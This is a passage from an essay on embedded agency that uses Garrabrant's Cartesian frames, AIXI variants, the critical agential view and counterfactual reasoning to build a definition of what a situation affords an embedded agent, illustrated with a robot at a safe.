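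The robot can also change its own memory. If it deletes the file with the code, it can no longer open the safe, although the safe and the arm are the same as before. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an extreme case, a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the environment computes the agent and may produce a new agent program at every step. Some of an agent's memory may also be outside it, like the burglar's slip of paper in the drawer. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports experiments in which the environment served as external memory for learning agents, although they had not set out to use it that way.

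Finally, the robot can compute only as much as its hardware allows. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as an automaton that its environment simulates, and shows that the automaton's number of internal states limits its capacity. Suppose our robot has lost the code and has only eight bits of memory, which gives it 256 internal states. If each state makes it try one code and it gets no information from outside, it can try at most 256 of the thousand codes before it repeats itself. But if the dial stays where the robot leaves it, the robot can try every code by repeatedly reading the dial and adding one. This takes very little memory because the dial's position records the last code tried.

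### A table of choices and worlds

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, provides a way to compare different boundaries. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of choices for the agent, a set of ways the environment can be, and a rule that gives a possible world for each combination. If the sets are small, we can write the frame as a table:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | UR | US |
| No umbrella | NR | NS |

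UR is the world in which the agent has an umbrella and it rains, and so on. Any set of worlds corresponds to a fact. For example, {UR, US} is the fact that the agent has an umbrella. For a set of worlds *S*, the agent can:

- *ensure* *S* if at least one row is entirely inside *S*;
- *prevent* *S* if at least one row is entirely outside *S*;
- *control* *S* if it can both ensure and prevent it;
- *observe* *S* if, for any two rows, some row matches the first wherever its own result is in *S* and matches the second everywhere else.

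"Ensure" is the "some choice, all outcomes" form again. "Observe" means that the agent can make its choice depend on whether *S* is true.

The agent in the table can control whether it has an umbrella, but it can't observe whether it is raining. To take an umbrella only in the rain, it would need a row with UR and NS, and the table has no such row. If we let it look out of the window first, it gets two more rows:

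| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | UR | US |
| No umbrella | NR | NS |
| Umbrella only in rain | UR | NS |
| Umbrella only in sun | NR | US |

The agent can now observe whether it is raining. It can also control whether its umbrella matches the weather, because one row contains only matches and another contains none. The table gives us no reason to treat carrying an umbrella as more basic than matching the weather, although we would normally call the first an action and the second a policy. Similarly, with few signals, we had no reason to prefer "the second lamp is on" to "the lamps match".

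### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

Garrabrant proves that nothing is both controllable and observable, provided that the table has at least one column.

To see why, suppose the agent could observe whether it has an umbrella. It would then need a row for this policy: "If I have an umbrella, do as in the 'no umbrella' row. If I don't, do as in the 'umbrella' row." In the rain, this row would have to contain NR if the agent has an umbrella and UR if it doesn't. But the agent has no umbrella in NR and has one in UR, so no such row is possible.

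The same contradiction arises whenever a column contains one world inside *S* and another outside it. If the agent can observe *S*, each column must therefore be entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it. But if the agent can control *S*, it has one row entirely inside *S* and another entirely outside, so every column contains worlds both inside and outside *S*.

This means that the agent can't base a choice on a fact that the same choice settles, though it can still look at its umbrella afterward.

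### Redrawing the table

If we move the boundary, the same four worlds give agents with very different abilities. There are 16 sets of worlds, counting the empty set and the set of all four:

| What counts as the agent | Rows | Columns | Sets it can control | Sets it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bystander with no choices | 1 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Someone who chooses without looking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
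| Someone who looks first | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The person and the weather together | 4 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses "observe" to mean only that an agent can make its choices conditional on something. In this sense the bystander can observe everything, odd as that seems. It has only one row, so it trivially follows every conditional policy, because both halves of the policy require the same choice.

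Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define four ways to redraw a table. *Committing* deletes rows, and *assuming* deletes columns. *Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, and *internalizing* does the reverse. In their example, a driver chooses a road, and the numbers show how much she likes each result:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
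| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The driver can ensure a result of at least 6 by taking the country road. If she commits to avoiding that road, she can ensure only 5. If we assume the sun will shine, she can ensure 7.

Many everyday ability statements depend on such assumptions. Garrabrant adds a column to the umbrella table for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, so every row contains the meteor world. The agent can't prevent any set that includes this world and can't ensure any set that leaves it out, so it controls nothing. We can say that the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella only if we assume that no meteor strikes.

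Internalizing is useful for Demski and Garrabrant's question about Emmy and her copy. Two copies of a program play a game in which each cooperates or defects. If we draw the boundary around one copy, it can ensure a score of 1 by defecting, but it can't ensure 2. If we move the other copy inside the boundary, the agent has four joint choices, which give the first copy 2, 0, 3 and 1. Deleting the rows in which the copies act differently leaves only the scores 2 and 1, so the agent can ensure 2. Whether the program "can score 2" therefore depends on where we draw the boundary, and we can say exactly which steps turn one table into the other.

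We can also merge worlds that differ only in details we don't care about. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone may or may not ask for chocolate, and the worlds record whether she gets an apple, an orange or chocolate. If we record only how much she enjoys her snack, the apple and the orange become the same world, and the four columns collapse into two. This never changes whether she can ensure a given level of enjoyment, because merging worlds adds no rows and each row still leads to the same levels. List's coarse descriptions, by contrast, could create new branches.

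*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes it as basic that the agent can freely choose from a set of options, which are the rows of the table. We could give the toy program two rows, "take 5" and "take 10", or treat it as a bystander with only one row. The theory compares these tables but gives no way to tell which is right. Its definition of "ensure" is modal and contains no "if", but a row that the agent won't choose still records what would happen if the agent chose it. Whoever fills in the table must therefore have already answered the counterfactual question.

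### Is there an agent at all?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that even whether a system is an agent depends on a chosen frame. By a "frame" they mean a set of decisions about how to judge the system, of which the boundary is only one. Their main example is a thermostat, and they start from a definition of agency with four conditions:

- An agent is distinct from its surroundings. Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. If a program learns with a neural network, we could likewise include the whole network in the agent or only its last few layers, and which policy is best can depend on where we draw the line.
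- An agent is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't meet this condition. Researchers have proposed a causal test, but its result depends on which variables we put in the causal model.
- An agent has a goal. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude such goals as meaningless, we need some further principle.
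- An agent adapts. The toy program responds to its payoffs, so in one sense it adapts. But the rule it follows never changes, so in another sense it doesn't.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that each condition requires a decision, but they also call these decisions arbitrary, which doesn't follow. McCarthy and Hayes preferred the Martian who saw separate people because few signals pass between people. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible way to select frames. Dependence on a frame also doesn't make something a matter of opinion. A train passenger's speed is different relative to the train and to the ground, but anyone can measure both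 and convert one into the other. The operations on Cartesian frames do some of this conversion for boundaries. Abel and colleagues offer no similar rules for goals or adaptation.

### Free inputs or predicted events?

AIXI treats its actions as free inputs. Each environment it considers assigns probabilities to percepts (observations and rewards) given its actions, but not to the actions themselves. An embedded agent's actions, however, are also events in the world, so a complete hypothesis about the world should predict them too.

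Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to do this, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, using a single distribution that is a weighted mixture of a very broad class of hypotheses. To evaluate an action, it calculates which percepts are likely given the history and that action.

Joint AIXI can fail even in a simple environment that sends back whatever bit the agent sends. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept does not converge to 1. Its hypotheses have to predict the actions as well as the percepts, and no program can generate these action sequences. AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses only have to predict the percepts.

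It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, since some of its hypotheses allow the sequence to end. Wyeth and Hutter also show that simply rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions. They think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

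They think more highly of "reflective" versions of AIXI, which use an oracle so that the agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself. But such an agent still has unlimited computation, so it isn't embedded the way our robot with eight bits of memory is.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats actions as predicted events when the agent learns and as free inputs when it chooses. The agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which includes both the agent and its environment. These beliefs yield a self-model, which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept given the history and the action. To find the best policy, the paper replaces the self-model with a freely chosen policy and keeps the environment model. This is much like McCarthy and Hayes's cut, except that the agent's action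 can still be evidence about which universe it is in.

An example with the payoffs from the cooperation game shows what difference this makes. Suppose an agent plays against a similar program and thinks two universes equally likely. In one, the other program cooperates, and the agent does so with probability 0.9. In the other, the other program defects, and the agent does so with probability 0.9. We can work out what each action is worth in two ways:

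| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| The action counts as evidence | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 |
| The action is an intervention | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 |

In the top row, the agent supposes that it cooperates and concludes that it is probably in the cooperative universe. In the bottom row, it updates its beliefs about universes only on percepts, not on its own actions, so both universes remain equally likely.

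Meulemans and colleagues say they chose the method in the top row because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions.

This method fails if the agent is certain it won't take an action, because the calculation then gives 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's beliefs give every possible history and action a probability above 0. The agent can meet this requirement by giving a little weight to a universe in which everything happens at random.

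That solves the problem of 0/0, but the answer may be worthless. Suppose the agent can take the five only in the random universe, and every universe it takes seriously rules that out. If the agent supposes it takes the five, it must conclude it is in the random universe. If payoffs there are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, it will expect about 50 from the five and prefer it to the ten. "Playing chicken" had a similar drawback in the troll problem.

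### Starting from what an agent could refute

All of these models start with a description of the world and then identify an agent within it. The *critical agential* view instead takes an agent's ability to observe, compute and act as basic, and defines causes and physical laws by what such an agent could refute. For example, an agent able to strike a match could refute "if someone strikes the match, it will light" by striking it and seeing no flame. To test a law of falling bodies, an agent can choose a height, drop an object from it and compare a printed record of the fall with the formula.

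If the agent can compute the output of a program *f*, it can refute the statement "I will take action *f*()" at will by computing *f*() and doing something else. So if "can" is basic, no such statement can be a law for the agent.

The argument shows only that a law of this kind is inconsistent with an agent being free to adopt any policy. The critical agential view assumes that freedom, so we shouldn't conclude that real programs escape determinism in this way.

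The view must also allow agents to be physical, so it needs a definition of a free agent running on a deterministic machine. Let *C* be a computer with a camera and a motor, and suppose the agent can look up the complete record of what *C* has done. The agent can refute "I effectively run on *C*" if it could adopt a policy under which, at some time, its observation or action would differ from *C*'s. If there is no such policy, the agent effectively runs on *C*. It may also run on other computers at the same time, as Emmy may if she has a copy. The circuit that fixes what the robot's arm does at noon creates an exception, because the agent's decision at noon then no longer matches the machine's action.

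Simulating *C* and then doing the opposite would not let the agent refute this claim too. Simulating *C* step by step up to time *t* takes the agent *t* steps, and by then time *t* has passed. A faster computer could finish the simulation early and send the agent a prediction. But the prediction would then be one of the agent's observations, so the simulation would have to include it before it had been computed. If the agent goes left when the prediction is "right" and right when it is "left", neither prediction can be correct.

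The argument from timing isn't quite enough, because a program's output is sometimes easier to work out than to simulate. But if the agent runs on *C*, any shortcut it uses is part of what *C* computes. If the agent does the opposite of what the shortcut predicts, *C* does too, so the prediction was wrong and there is no contradiction between what the agent does and what *C* does.

Drescher explains choice in the opposite order. He starts with a universe whose whole history is settled and asks whether a machine's actions make sense as means to its goals, for instance whether the machine would have reached its goal if it had acted otherwise. If such questions have answers, the machine is making choices. His account explains what it is for a deterministic machine to choose, but it relies on "would have". The critical agential view instead relies on an unexplained "can", which is the notion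 an account of ability is supposed to explain.

The two views are unlikely to differ on the result of any experiment. Defenders of the agential view argue that physics depends on agency, since we believe physical theories because scientists have been able to test them. One could reply that testing requires only counterfactuals, such as "if we ran this experiment and got that result, the theory would be false", which can be true whether or not anyone is able to run the experiment.

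### Can we explain counterfactuals without using any?

The test for running on *C* refers to policies that the agent doesn't adopt. If *C* is deterministic, the agent follows only one policy, so applying the test means asking what *C* would have done if the agent had followed another. Some critics think every account has this problem, because counterfactuals make sense only to someone who already reasons with them.

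They argue that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. If counterfactuals are built into the way we think, we can describe them only from within that way of thinking. If we adopted them as a useful tool, we have to justify them by comparing how we would do with other tools in other circumstances, and that comparison is itself counterfactual.

Several replies are possible:

- A machine can follow rules for handling "if" statements without having a concept of counterfactuals. Critics answer that we still need the concept to understand what the machine is doing.
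- Pearl's method calculates the effects of an intervention from a set of equations, with no circularity in the calculation. But we have to know what the equations say about interventions before we can use them in this way.
- Evolution may have given us our habits of counterfactual reasoning because creatures with these habits actually survived more often. This explains why we have the habits, but not why we should trust them in a new case such as a game against a copy.
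- All justification is circular at some point, since we can't defend our ways of reasoning without reasoning. If so, the problem isn't special to counterfactuals.

The last reply seems the strongest, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped to define "can" without presupposing something like it. We can still take on the more modest project of stating clearly which suppositions an ability statement uses. Once we have the table, we can check whether Ann can light the corridor, and we can argue about the table separately.

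### What an embedded affordance must specify

We can now say what a definition of affordance for an embedded agent has to include:

What a situation affords an agent is relative to a boundary between agent and environment, a starting time, the agent's knowledge and a limit on computation. Given these, the situation affords the agent a result if some program that fits inside the boundary and stays within the limit would, when run from the starting time, bring about the result in every situation consistent with what the agent knows.

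This combines a possibility claim, "some program", with a counterfactual, "would bring about the result". It varies the program instead of supposing that a fixed program returns something else, so the supposition isn't a counterpossible. The example of the robot at the safe shows why we need each of the four conditions.

What an agent can do depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose one machine stores the code to a safe and another has the arm to open it. The safe affords opening to the two machines together, but to the machine with the arm alone only if we assume that the other will send the code. We must also specify what may vary inside the boundary. If the toy program's source code is inside and may vary, the table affords taking the five, because a program consisting of `return "take 5"` would take it. If we count the source code as part of the situation, the table affords taking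 only the ten.

Affordances can change over time. The safe affords opening before the robot deletes its file, but not after. We also have to consider the program's whole course of action, not just separate commands. "Cut the cable" and "dial 417" may each work when the robot starts, but "cut the cable, then dial 417" doesn't.

If a burglar has never seen the code, "Dial 417" may open the safe in the actual situation, but it does not open it in every situation consistent with what the burglar knows. We therefore have to say whether we mean the objective or the subjective sense of "can".

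**Computation.** Suppose the robot has the safe's code in an encrypted file. It also has the password, but decrypting the file would take a year, and the owner will move the safe in an hour. If we assume that the robot knows every consequence of its knowledge, then it knows the code is 417, so "dial 417" counts as a suitable program and we wrongly conclude that the robot can open the safe. We could count other codes as possible until the robot has had time to rule them out, but that requires a counterpossible, the logically impossible supposition that this file decrypts to a different code. It is better to require one program that works for many different encrypted files. "Dial 417" fails for most of them, and a program that decrypts each file takes too long. Whoever makes the ability statement therefore has to choose the range of files as well as the deadline.
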